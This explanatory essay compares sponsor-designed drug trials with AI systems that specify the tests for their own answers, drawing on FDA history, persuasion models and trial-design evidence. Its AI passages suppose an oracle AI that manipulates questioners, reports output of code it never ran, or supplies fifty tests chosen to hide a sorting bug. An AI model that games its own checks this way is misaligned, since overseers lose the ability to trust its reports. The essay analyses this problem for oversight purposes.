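# Sponsor-designed drug trials as a precedent for AI systems that design the tests of their own answers

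## How a drug maker comes to test its own drug, and an AI its own answer

A clinical trial is an experiment in people that measures what a medical treatment does. In the United States, a company may sell a new drug only after trials have given good evidence that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Usually the company that hopes to sell the drug also designs, pays for and reports those trials. Regulators call the party that initiates and pays for a trial its sponsor. Medical researchers have studied for decades how this arrangement affects the evidence. Their findings may bear on a newer case, in which an AI system answers a question and also proposes the test by which people should judge its answer.

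### From the laboratory to approval

A sponsor begins with laboratory and animal tests. Before it gives the drug to people, it sends the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the animal data, details of manufacture and a plan for the proposed studies. Testing in people then proceeds in phases, for which the FDA's *Step 3* gives typical numbers. Phase 1 mainly tests how much of the drug the body tolerates. It takes several months and involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. About 70% of drugs go on to phase 2, in which up to several hundred patients take the drug for up to two years. These studies reveal side effects and help the sponsor plan phase 3, but they are too small to establish a benefit. About a third of the drugs in phase 2 continue to phase 3, which involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. Of the drugs that enter phase 3, 25 to 30% get past it. At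 these rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get past phase 3. Phase 4 studies follow approval.

The main evidence for a drug's approval comes from its pivotal trials, which are usually in phase 3. Patients who take a useless drug often get better, so these trials must do more than observe whether patients improve. The US regulation, the FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, lists three influences that a trial must separate from the drug's effect: spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect (improvement from the expectation of being helped) and biased observation.

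Investigators compare groups of patients, known as arms. One arm receives the new drug, and another receives a comparator, which may be a placebo (a dummy pill), another drug or usual care. For example, a trial of the antidepressants paroxetine and venlafaxine against a placebo, a combination Oostrom mentions in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), has three arms. Investigators assign patients to arms at random. This randomisation makes the arms alike on average in age, severity of illness and everything that nobody thought to measure, so the natural course of the disease affects them equally. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is taking what, which keeps their hopes from favouring one arm.

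The sponsor also has to define what counts as success. An endpoint is an outcome the trial measures, such as a score on a depression scale after eight weeks, and the primary endpoint is the one used to judge whether the trial has succeeded. Some trials use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival. Most trials are designed to show that the new drug is better than the comparator. Others are designed to show only that it is not much worse, and for these the sponsor sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as "not inferior".

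Even then, one arm can do better by luck. Statisticians therefore calculate the probability that a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if the drug had no effect. If that probability is below a threshold, commonly 5%, they call the result statistically significant. The threshold limits how often an ineffective drug passes. The power of the trial is the probability that a drug with a real effect of a given size passes, and it grows with the number of patients.

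How much protection the threshold gives depends on who chooses to take the test. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which companies know whether their drugs work and the regulator does not. A trial costs $10 million, and a worthless drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. If approval brings in $100 million, a company with a worthless drug can expect 0.05 × $100 million − $10 million, a loss of $5 million, so it does not run the trial. If approval brings in $1 billion, the same company can expect a gain of $40 million and runs the trial. If there were 20 worthless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be worthless, even with no misconduct in any trial. A stricter threshold of 0.5% would make the trial unprofitable for that company again.

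### Who writes the protocol, and why the company must prove its case

According to the FDA, the researcher or manufacturer writes a trial's plan, called the protocol, and so decides who may take part, how many patients to enrol, how long to follow them, whether to have a control group, what dose to give, what to measure and when, and how to analyse the data. The agency offers advice, but companies are free to ignore it, and the agency "allows wide latitude in clinical trial design" so long as a trial is thoughtfully planned and protects its participants. FDA staff have 30 days to review the first application and can halt a study but rarely do. The agency's listed grounds for a halt concern risk to participants, unqualified investigators, misleading material for volunteers and missing information about risks. A poorly chosen comparator is not on that list, although the law lets the agency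 add grounds by regulation.

Sponsors often do much more than plan the trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on how to report randomised trials, reprints the funding statement of a trial paid for by the drug company Merck Sharp and Dohme. The company had a role in designing the trial, in collecting, analysing and interpreting the data, and in writing the report, which three of its employees helped to draft. The guideline also reprints a statement from a trial funded with charitable and United Nations money, whose funders had no role in any of these tasks.

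American law once put the burden of proof on the government rather than the seller. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could market a drug without sending the government any information, and officials who wanted it off the market had to prove that its label was false (Meadows, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, 2006). A 1912 amendment covered false claims of cure, but officials had to prove intent to defraud. They took the promoter of Banbar, a horsetail extract sold for diabetes, to court and presented the death certificates of diabetics who had used it, but the jury found for the promoter.

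Congress shifted the burden of proof to drug makers in two steps. In 1938, after a poisonous ingredient in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed 107 people, it required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it, though an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not act in time. In 1962, amid public alarm over thalidomide, a sleeping pill linked to malformations in thousands of babies in Western Europe, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments. These also required a company to supply "substantial evidence" that its drug was effective, and barred it from selling the drug until the FDA had expressly approved it.

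The current statute, printed in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. The government must refuse an application that lacks this evidence, and officials no longer need to show that the drug fails. The experts must have scientific training and experience, but they need not be independent of the applicant. Another provision rewards companies for sponsoring trials. When new trials that a company conducted or sponsored are essential to the approval of a drug whose active ingredient was already approved, a rival who wants to rely on those trials must generally wait three years.

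Nor does the government run trials of its own as a cross-check. The company tests the drug and sends in the evidence, and a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists reviews it, as the FDA's *Development & Approval Process* explains. The agency does some limited research but does not itself test the drugs it approves. (How many trials it expects is a separate matter, and the number has been falling.)

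There is a reasonable case for having drug makers test their own drugs. The firm that stands to profit, rather than the taxpayer, pays for the many failures, and it knows the drug better than anyone else. Once the results are public, other people can use them at almost no cost. Other industries have similar arrangements. Oostrom points out that car makers run fuel-economy tests on their own vehicles and that sunscreen manufacturers pay laboratories to test their products.

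### Who pays, and how much

Industry's share of trials depends heavily on which trials are counted. In *Characteristics of interventional clinical trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, 2018–2023*, Sullenger, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that industry funded 35.8% of the trials with an American site that started in 2023. But that total includes many small studies and behavioural treatments that no company sells. The relevant figure for approval is industry's share of phase 3 trials of drugs and biological products, which was 86% (582 of 677) among those that started in 2018.

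A different count shows a similar trend for recent years. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) covers the registered studies of every novel drug that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. Studies sponsored only by industry made up 44.6% of the total for drugs approved in 2016 and 80.4% for those approved in 2024. The rise was far from smooth (the figure for 2020 was 42.2%), so the two end points probably make the trend look steadier than it was.

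Few parties other than a drug's maker have both the money and the motive to pay for a late-stage trial. Thomas Moore of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices and his colleagues estimated that the median cost of 138 pivotal trials was $19 million, according to Brennan's *Phase 3 Trial Costs Estimated at $19M, Study Finds* (2018). The most expensive trials cost more than a hundred times as much as the cheapest. Size explains much of this difference. *From Signal to Certainty*, an article on trials in lung disease, puts the cost at $5.9 million for a trial with 100 patients or fewer and up to $77.2 million for one with more than 1,000. Oostrom cites a mean of $35 million, which is higher than the median, as expected when a few very expensive trials pull up the average. Estimates also differ by method, and *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* lists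 published medians as high as $200 million.

Public bodies can run trials for much less than drug companies. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on writing trial protocols, the median industry-funded phase 3 trial cost about £16.9 million in one study, while trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research averaged about £1.3 million. The two sets of trials differ, so the gap does not measure waste. But a doctor who doubts a published result could not afford even the cheaper trial.

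The sponsor has far more at stake than the price of one trial. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates the median cost of research and development at $708 million for each drug newly approved in 2019, and the mean at $1.31 billion, counting abandoned projects and the cost of capital. By the time a company drafts a phase 3 protocol, it has already spent much of that money and needs the trial to succeed.

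### An oracle that proposes its own test

The AI side of the comparison starts with a safety proposal called an oracle AI, a system that only answers questions and has no other means of acting in the world. It is usually imagined as far more capable than people. *Oracle AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a website about reasoning and AI, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) later examined the idea in *Thinking inside the box*. They worried that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power to steer the future, and asked how far people could reduce the danger by confining it to answering questions. They discussed physical isolation, the chance that the oracle might manipulate the people it talks to, which questions are safe to ask, and how to measure its accuracy. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted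 AI but would still be dangerous.

Accuracy is the part of the problem that resembles drug approval. People ask an oracle questions they cannot answer themselves, and often they cannot tell from reading an answer whether it is right. One remedy is to require every answer to come with a test that people can carry out without trusting the oracle. The test might be a laboratory experiment, a program to run or a suite of software tests. An AI that delivers code with tests for it already works this way, though it need not be superintelligent or limited to answering questions. Below, the answerer is the AI system that gives an answer and specifies the test, and the questioner is the person or body that asked and must decide whether to accept the answer.

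For some questions, the answerer has no choices to make about the test. Anyone who asks for the prime factors of a large number can multiply the proposed factors together and check that each is prime, and no other test would give a different result. But if the question is which coating best protects a ship's hull from rust, somebody has to choose the type of steel, the saltiness of the water, the rival coatings, the length of the experiment and the way to measure rust. A sponsor makes much the same decisions in a drug trial's protocol, and an answerer that specifies the test makes all of them.

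The roles then match as follows.

| In a drug trial | With an AI answer |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | Answerer |
| Regulator | Questioner |
| Drug and the claim on its label | Answer |
| Protocol | Test specification |
| Clinics that carry out the trial | People who run the test |

Bates and colleagues apply their model almost as broadly, to regulators who assess drugs, journal reviewers who assess scientific claims and managers who assess software engineers' work. The analogy between drug sponsors and AI systems is imperfect in some ways. A sponsor wants revenue, whereas an AI has a comparable motive to pass only if its training has produced one. A questioner who dislikes a software test can also often run a different one the same afternoon, which no drug regulator can do with a trial.

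### A faked result and a chosen test

A claim that has passed its test can still mislead in two ways. The first is that the reported result may be false. A company could invent patients, and an AI could report the output of a program it never ran. Reproducing the test is a good defence against this, because other people who follow the same instructions will get a different result. This is the main reason to ask an oracle for a test that others can check.

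Alternatively, the result may be true but the test a poor guide to the question. A new painkiller might work better than a placebo but less well than the cheap pill patients already take. If its maker compares it with the placebo, the trial will probably favor the new drug. The data would be genuine, and a second team that repeated the trial would probably get the same result, but a doctor who switched patients to the new pill because of it would leave them worse off.

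In the example from Bates and colleagues, the 5% threshold limits errors only for the comparison the sponsor chose, which is with a placebo. A drug with no effect passes one placebo trial 5% of the time and two independent trials 0.25% of the time, so repetition removes most lucky passes. The inferior painkiller does have an effect, so at 80% power it passes one placebo trial 80% of the time and two independent trials 64% of the time. If a doctor wants to know whether to replace the old pill, all of those passes are false positives.

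The same thing can happen with code. Suppose an AI writes a program to sort lists of numbers, and the program silently drops any number that occurs twice. The AI supplies fifty test lists, none of which contains a repeated number. Anyone who runs the tests will correctly find that the program passes all of them.

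## Why an honestly run test can mislead when an interested party chose it

Economists and statisticians have used simple models to show that a regulator can approve many useless drugs even when nobody fakes a result. This can happen even if the regulator reasons perfectly and knows the sponsor chose the test.

### The sponsor's best test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report whatever he finds. The judge knows all this. The example works equally well with a drug company and the FDA, and *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (2023) uses that version.

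Suppose that 30% of the drugs of some kind work and the rest are useless. The sponsor and the regulator both know this figure, called the prior, but neither knows whether this particular drug works. The regulator approves a drug if, after seeing the test result, it puts the chance that the drug works at 50% or more. It would refuse every drug without a test, because 30% is too low, and would approve exactly the 30% that work if the test were perfect.

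The sponsor can do better with a worse test. Let every working drug pass, and let q be the false-pass rate, the probability that a useless drug passes. Out of 1,000 drugs, the 300 that work pass along with 700q that do not, so the chance that a drug works, given that it has passed, is

300 / (300 + 700q).

The chance that a drug that passes works is at least one half as long as 700q is no more than 300, so the sponsor sets q at 3/7. The regulator then approves 600 of the 1,000 drugs, half of which do not work. It knows that the test is lenient and why the sponsor chose it, and it correctly concludes that a drug that passes has an even chance of working.

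But the test doesn't increase the number of correct decisions. If the regulator refused every drug without any test, it would be correct in 700 cases. With the sponsor's test, it correctly approves 300 drugs and correctly refuses 400, which is also 700.

The test's only errors are passing drugs that don't work, since every working drug passes. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, the regulator can be certain it is right when it does what the sponsor least wants. An auditor who re-examined only the refused drugs would therefore find nothing wrong with the test.

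If a drug "works" only when it is better than the pill patients already take, a placebo trial can pass nearly all the drugs that work and also a large share of those that do not. It can do this while keeping to the usual 5% limit on false passes, because in a placebo trial that limit covers only drugs that are no better than placebo. A sponsor could therefore propose such a trial, though it could not openly propose one with a false-pass rate of 3/7.

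### Stricter thresholds and rival tests

If the regulator demands more certainty, the sponsor designs a better test. Let p be the prior probability that a drug works, and t the probability the regulator requires before approving it. The sponsor's best test leads to approval with probability p/t, and a share 1 − t of the approved drugs is useless. With a prior of 30%, the results for 1,000 drugs are as follows.

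| Belief required | False-pass rate the sponsor chooses | Drugs approved | Useless drugs among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.9% | 600 | 300 |
| 75% | 14.3% | 400 | 100 |
| 90% | 4.8% | 333 | 33 |
| 95% | 2.3% | 316 | 16 |

All 300 working drugs still pass in every row, so strictness doesn't keep any working drug from patients here. In real trials, however, a sponsor can cut the false-pass rate only by failing more of the working drugs or by enrolling more patients. A stricter threshold also helps only if a law or a firm practice binds the regulator to it. Suppose the regulator announces a threshold of 75% but would prefer to approve any drug that is more likely than not to work. When a drug arrives with a 60% chance of working, the regulator will be tempted to approve it anyway, and a sponsor that expects this will design its test for 50%.

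A rival with its own test can also force the sponsor to be informative. Suppose another company wants the drug refused and can run a further test on the 600 drugs that passed. It needs only a test that identifies 3 of the 300 working drugs and gives the same result for all the others. Of the remaining 597 drugs, 297 work. That is just under half, so the regulator refuses them all, and approvals fall from 600 to 3. A sponsor that foresees this does best to run the perfect test itself, because once the regulator knows whether each drug works, no further test can change its decisions. The regulator then approves 300 drugs, all of which work. The threat of the rival's test produces this result even though the test itself would keep 297 working drugs off the market.

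This result requires a rival that can run any test it likes for free. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) found that competition has no uniform effect on how much information is revealed, and that much depends on which tests each party can run. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) considers rivals that each disclose information about their own proposal to win the same customer. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (Wu and Ye) found that laboratory participants in the sponsor's position chose noisy tests, and that those in the regulator's position went along with them. Two participants competing in the sponsor's position revealed more in total than one. In medicine, the cost of a late-stage trial keeps most potential rivals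 out.

### How far the assumptions hold

In the model, the sponsor must report whatever the test shows. Kamenica and Gentzkow name drug trials as an especially clear case, because a company must submit the design to the FDA beforehand and leading medical journals require it to be publicly registered before patients enrol. They also show that the sponsor gains nothing from a right to withhold results if the regulator knows which test the sponsor ran and can verify whatever it reports, because the regulator can then assume that withheld results are unfavourable.

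The assumption that the sponsor and the regulator share a prior is harder to defend. A sponsor has usually studied its drug for years and knows more about it than the regulator does. It may also misjudge what the regulator believes, and its best test in the model leaves no room for error. If the regulator's prior were 25% instead of 30%, a pass on the same test would raise its belief to only 44%, and it would refuse every drug. A sensible sponsor would therefore choose a somewhat stricter test. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who does not know the prior, although the judge does.

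A sponsor also cannot order any test it likes. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck, 2021) analyses trials with several phases in which some experiments are fixed in advance and the sponsor chooses only the rest. Such limits reduce what the sponsor can gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their model gives an upper bound on this gain when the regulator draws correct conclusions, since no other way of communicating would serve the sponsor better.

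A sponsor can design a trial around a regulator's decision rule even if the regulator does not reason by the laws of probability. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) presents a method for designing an experiment around someone else's decision rule. The designer may be uncertain about the rule and only needs to be able to evaluate it on simulated data. The paper also notes that designing trials around a prescribed significance test has long been a theme in medical statistics.

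Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing two parties' preferences closer together can reduce the information that passes between them. A sponsor that cared more about patients, and so had interests closer to the regulator's, might therefore choose a less informative test.

### Repeating the test in private

The regulator in that model knows exactly which test the sponsor ran. Without that knowledge, a strict test can turn into a lenient one. Suppose the regulator insists on a false-pass rate a, and the sponsor privately runs the test k times and reports only a success. If the attempts are independent, a useless drug fails all of them with probability (1 − a)^k, so the chance of at least one pass is

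1 − (1 − a)^k.

If a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing each independent test, its chance of passing at least one is 23% in five attempts, 40% in ten and 64% in twenty. The chance first exceeds 50% at the fourteenth attempt.

Suppose 300 of the same 1,000 drugs work, and a working drug passes any single trial 80% of the time. If each sponsor runs one trial and reports it, 240 working drugs and 35 useless ones pass, so 87% of the drugs that pass work. If each sponsor can make twenty private attempts, almost all 300 working drugs pass, but so do 449 useless ones, and the share that works falls to 40%. A regulator that doesn't know about the repeated attempts still believes the share is 87% and approves all 749. A fully informed regulator would approve at most 600, whatever test the sponsors chose.

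A regulator that knew about the twenty attempts would refuse these drugs, because only 40% of them work, which is below its threshold. With ten attempts, however, 52% of the drugs that pass work, and the regulator would approve them even if it knew about the attempts. Running a standard 5% test ten times in private thus gives the sponsor almost exactly the test it would choose in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Nearly every working drug passes, and so do 40% of the useless ones, compared with 43% under the sponsor's ideal test.

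A regulator who knows k, the number of attempts, can easily correct for it statistically. For twenty attempts, a limit of 0.26% on each keeps the overall false-pass rate at 5%. Finding out k is harder, and is one purpose of registration. Doctors face the same problem when failed trials are less likely to be published than successful ones, a distortion called publication bias.

The formula ignores the cost of each attempt and assumes that the attempts are independent. Twenty separate trials at $10 million each would cost $200 million, which few sponsors would spend on a drug they doubted. Twenty outcome measures or subgroups within one trial cost far less, as do twenty runs of a software test by an AI system. But results from the same patients tend to be correlated, so the chance of a false pass is usually lower than the formula gives, though still above 5%.

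Repeating a trial can also do harm when the regulator sees every result, if it accepts one success despite a failure. Bates and colleagues consider a rule under which a drug needs to succeed in only one of two trials. At the usual 5% significance level, a useless drug shows a statistically significant benefit in 2.5% of trials, so it has a 4.94% chance of passing this rule. They point to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without.

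### Reporting the best of the data

A researcher can also select observations within a study. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) analyses a researcher who collects k observations and reports only the n most favourable. It also applies the idea to a treatment given to the healthiest patients rather than to random ones. The evaluator knows about the selection and allows for it, and is often better off than with random data.

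Suppose a drug's true effect is either 0 or 1, and each observation equals that effect plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. An evaluator who sees one random observation and wants to accept only 5% of useless drugs must set the threshold at 1.64, which about 26% of working drugs exceed. If the evaluator instead sees the highest of twenty observations, the threshold must rise to 2.80 to still accept only 5% of useless drugs, but 52% of working drugs now exceed it. This is because the highest of twenty observations varies less than a single observation, so it is a more precise measurement once the evaluator corrects for how it was selected.

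Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection helps with normal noise but hurts with exponential noise, whose thicker upper tail makes the best observation more likely to be a fluke. In the same example with exponential noise, the share of working drugs accepted falls slightly, from 13.6% to 13.0%. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases. With Gumbel noise, taking the best of k draws shifts every result upward by the same amount, so the evaluator subtracts the shift and is exactly as well informed as before. The researcher has paid for nineteen extra observations to no purpose, and would have been better off making a binding promise not to collect them.

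These results compare selected observations with the same number of random ones. An evaluator who saw all twenty observations would accept 99.8% of working drugs in the normal example, so selection remains far worse than full disclosure. Tolerating selection may still benefit an evaluator who can read only a limited amount, because if selection raises the chance of acceptance, the researcher has a reason to collect more data.

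The evaluator also has to know k. An evaluator who mistakes the best of twenty observations for a single random one, and leaves the bar at 1.64, accepts 64% of useless drugs, the figure the repetition formula gives. Even so, Di Tillio and colleagues find that unnoticed selection can help an evaluator who starts out strongly inclined to refuse. If the evaluator sets the bar at 4 for 34,000 drugs, of which 1,000 work, single random observations lead to the acceptance of about one working drug and one useless drug. With the best of twenty, the evaluator accepts about 27 working drugs and 21 useless ones, a small net gain if the two kinds of error matter equally. Selection helps here because it offsets some of the evaluator's excessive caution. Relying on this would be unwise, since uncertainty about k generally makes the evaluator's decisions worse.

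### The price of entry

A sponsor decides whether to test a drug as well as how to test it. If approval is worth $1 billion and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing, as in the earlier example, even a company that knows its drug is useless expects a net gain of $40 million from a $10 million trial. In general, testing a useless drug is profitable on average whenever the false-pass rate exceeds the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval, which is 1% in this example.

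Bates and colleagues applied this reasoning to three simplified versions of the FDA's requirements, assuming total phase 3 costs of $50 million. The table gives the profit a company could expect from submitting a placebo.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in both of two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
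| Success in one trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

A standard that deters companies from testing an ordinary drug they know is useless can therefore still make such a trial worthwhile if the drug would be very profitable. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the deterrent effect of lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation, insurers' reluctance to pay for a drug with weak evidence, and the FDA's discretion to ask for more evidence. The calculation also assumes that the company knows its drug is useless, which is seldom true.

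### Statistical contracts and e-values

One remedy is to make the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. Bates and colleagues propose a "statistical contract", in which the regulator publishes a menu of licence functions, each setting the maximum profit a company may earn for every possible trial result. The company picks one, pays for the trial and receives a licence with the profit cap set for its result. The regulator includes a function on the menu only if a useless drug would earn, on average, no more than the trial costs, so a company that knows its drug is useless has no reason to take part.

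Such functions correspond exactly to e-values. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis, here that the drug is useless. Someone who stakes a dollar on a bet that pays back the e-value in dollars cannot expect to profit if the drug is useless, so a large payout is evidence that it works. The regulator obtains a permitted licence by multiplying an e-value by the cost of the trial.

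The simplest e-value comes from an ordinary test with a 5% false-pass rate. It equals 20 if the drug passes and 0 if it fails, so its average for a useless drug is 0.05 × 20 = 1. If the trial costs $10 million, a company whose drug passes gets a licence to make up to 20 times that, or $200 million, in profit. A company with a useless drug can expect at best to break even (0.05 × $200 million − $10 million = 0), while a company whose drug has an 80% chance of passing can expect to gain up to $150 million.

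If the market is worth $1 billion, the second company will want a bigger licence, and it can get one by choosing a harder test. Passing a 1% test gives an e-value of 100 and a licence for the full $1 billion. In a trial of the same size, its drug would pass about 56% of the time (assuming a normally distributed test statistic), for an expected gain of about $550 million. The regulator does not need to know how large the market is, because the company has a reason to choose the right level of strictness. The cap need not hold good drugs back much, either. If a drug improves the outcome by a fifth of a standard deviation, a well-chosen e-value typically grows by about 2% with each patient and reaches 100 after about 230 patients.

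Bates and colleagues prove that contracts of this kind, and only these, give the regulator the best worst-case guarantee when it does not know how many of the drugs are useless. These contracts also remove the expected profit from repeated trials, as long as the company pays for each one. With the 5% test, a useless drug needs an average of twenty attempts to pass, which cost the full $200 million that the licence is worth. The contract fails if the company can repeat the test for free. If it could analyse one $10 million trial in twenty independent ways and submit the best result, its useless drug would have a 64% chance of a $200 million licence.

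The scheme is far from current practice. The FDA does not cap the profits on a drug and would need new powers to do so.

### Uncertain companies, larger trials and interim results

*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) relaxes some of these assumptions by allowing for companies that are unsure whether their drugs work and that dislike risk. When approval is worth only $100 million, a company that is sure its drug is useless stays out of the $10 million trial. But one that gives its drug a 7% chance of working has a 10.3% chance of approval (0.07 × 0.80 + 0.93 × 0.05), which is just enough to justify the cost. If all applicants were like this one, 45% of the approved drugs would be useless. Shi and colleagues infer what a company must believe about its drug from its decision to enter, and use this to calculate an upper limit on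 the share of approvals that are false. A company that dislikes risk needs better odds before it enters, so its approved drugs are more likely to work.

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models a company that also chooses how many patients to enrol. If its drug is worse than existing treatment, the company runs the smallest trial the rules permit, because a larger one would be more likely to reveal that the drug is inferior. At the model's critical significance threshold, a company whose drug is exactly as good as existing treatment breaks even. A stricter threshold still keeps out all the inferior drugs but also discourages makers of effective drugs with modest sales, so the regulator should never set the threshold below the critical level. For a cancer drug with $5 billion in revenue, the paper puts that level between 10% and 20%, well above the customary 5%.

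That estimate depends on which costs are counted. The median fixed cost of a cancer drug, $648 million, includes research and development and equals 13% of the $5 billion in revenue. A company that learns late in development that its drug is weak has already spent most of that money, so it compares the revenue only with the cost of the remaining trials. If those cost $50 million, the critical level is about 1%. The case for a more lenient threshold is therefore weak late in development, when a company is most tempted to bluff by testing a drug it knows is weak.

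Trials also produce results before they end, and a company that may stop whenever the results look good has in effect repeated its test. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends statistical contracts to this case. It uses e-processes, running versions of the e-value whose expected value stays at or below one for a useless drug no matter when the company stops. For such a drug, the probability that the e-process ever reaches a level L is at most 1/L. A regulator could therefore promise a company running a $10 million trial a licence worth $100 million when the e-process first reaches 20, and another $500 million when it reaches 100. A useless drug would earn at most $100 million/20 + $500 million/100 = $10 million on average, which is what the trial costs, even if the company checked the data every day. The paper assumes, however,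 that the company pays once at the start, whereas a real sponsor pays for each additional patient.

None of these contracts determines which null hypothesis the regulator should test. Suppose the hypothesis is that a drug is no better than a placebo, and a company has a painkiller that beats the placebo but not a cheap older pill. The company's claim to beat the placebo is true, so its evidence and its licence both grow as it enrols more patients. To deter that company, the regulator would have to require a comparison with the older pill.

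## Choosing the comparator, the doses and the margin

Trials of schizophrenia drugs show how much a sponsor's choices can matter, because several companies have tested their competing drugs against one another. If one drug is better than another, it should tend to win whoever pays for the trial. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) collected 42 reports of randomised trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs head to head, 33 of them sponsored by drug companies.

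Two physicians who had not helped design the study rated the abstracts of the 30 sponsored reports that were suitable for blind rating. They saw the drugs as "Drug A" and "Drug B", without doses, and did not know who had funded the trials. On the six-point scale that Heres and colleagues used, a 4 meant that the drugs were about equal but the sponsor's had minor advantages, and a 6 meant that the sponsor's drug should become the standard treatment. Both physicians judged that 27 of the 30 abstracts favoured the sponsor's drug, including 19 of the 21 that had gone through peer review.

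If each drug had an even chance of winning, the sponsor's drug would win 27 or more of 30 trials about four times in a million. That calculation alone proves little, because companies do not choose comparators at random. It is harder to explain why the winner between the same two drugs depended on which maker had paid for the trial. When Heres and colleagues grouped 21 reports by pair of drugs and by sponsor, the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 18. Two of the researchers, who knew who had sponsored each trial, then read the full reports to look for features that might have helped the sponsor's drug.

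### An easy opponent

A sponsor first chooses what to compare its drug with. The painkiller in the earlier example beat a placebo but not a cheap older pill. A trial against an outdated treatment can mislead doctors in the same way.

Weak comparators are fairly common in cancer trials. According to *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*, 16 of the 97 cancer drug approvals that the FDA granted between 2013 and 2018 rested on trials with suboptimal controls, meaning that either no relevant guideline recommended the control treatment or earlier evidence had shown it to be inferior to another available therapy. The paper also cites a count of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, of which 7 assigned patients to a control treatment although a better one existed.

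Some cases are less clear-cut. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* discusses two placebo-controlled trials, one of abiraterone and one of enzalutamide, in men whose prostate cancer had progressed after chemotherapy. Doctors already had several active treatments, though their effects were modest. The paper accepts the placebo as defensible but argues that a treatment of the doctor's choice might have been closer to real practice, and that the trials probably overestimated the gain in survival. It is more critical of later trials that gave the same drugs before chemotherapy and again used a placebo.

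A company can also avoid testing its drug against a rival's. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* examined 577 registered trials involving the 15 companies with the most trials. Of these, 187 used a placebo as the comparator, and 105 compared different doses of one treatment or different ways of giving it. The remaining 285 compared active treatments, and 47% of those tested only products that belonged to a single company.

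### Too little, too much or too slowly

A sponsor that tests its drug against a rival's must also choose the rival's dose. For many drugs, the benefit levels off as the dose rises, while the side effects keep increasing. Too low a dose makes the rival look less effective, and too high a dose makes it look harder to tolerate and may add no benefit.

Heres and colleagues found both patterns. The table compares the doses they considered suitable with those in some of the trials they criticised.

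| Drug | Suitable dose per day | Dose in some trials | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risperidone | 4–8 mg | Up to 12 mg | More side effects, no added benefit |
| Olanzapine | Up to 20 mg, the most effective dose | No more than 15 mg | Less benefit |
| Clozapine, in treatment-resistant patients | Up to 600 mg, perhaps 900 mg | Below 400 mg on average | Less benefit |

Risperidone's own manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials, while competitors consistently used more. Some trials left out the 4 mg dose that experts had come to recommend. Others made 4 mg the minimum, so doctors could not go lower when a patient developed side effects. Some trials did not restrict olanzapine, however. *Change in level of productivity in the treatment of schizophrenia* draws on six trials that compared olanzapine with other drugs, and all six allowed 20 mg. In one, patients took 10 to 20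 mg of olanzapine or 4 to 12 mg of risperidone.

Some evidence suggests that clozapine's dose affected its results. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, a later study that pooled 78 blinded trials with 13,558 participants, found no significant difference between clozapine and risperidone overall. But in the two trials with average clozapine doses above 400 mg, clozapine did better than risperidone by 6.6 points on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), the standard measure of schizophrenia symptoms. This result comes from only two trials, and clozapine still did not do better than olanzapine at the higher doses.

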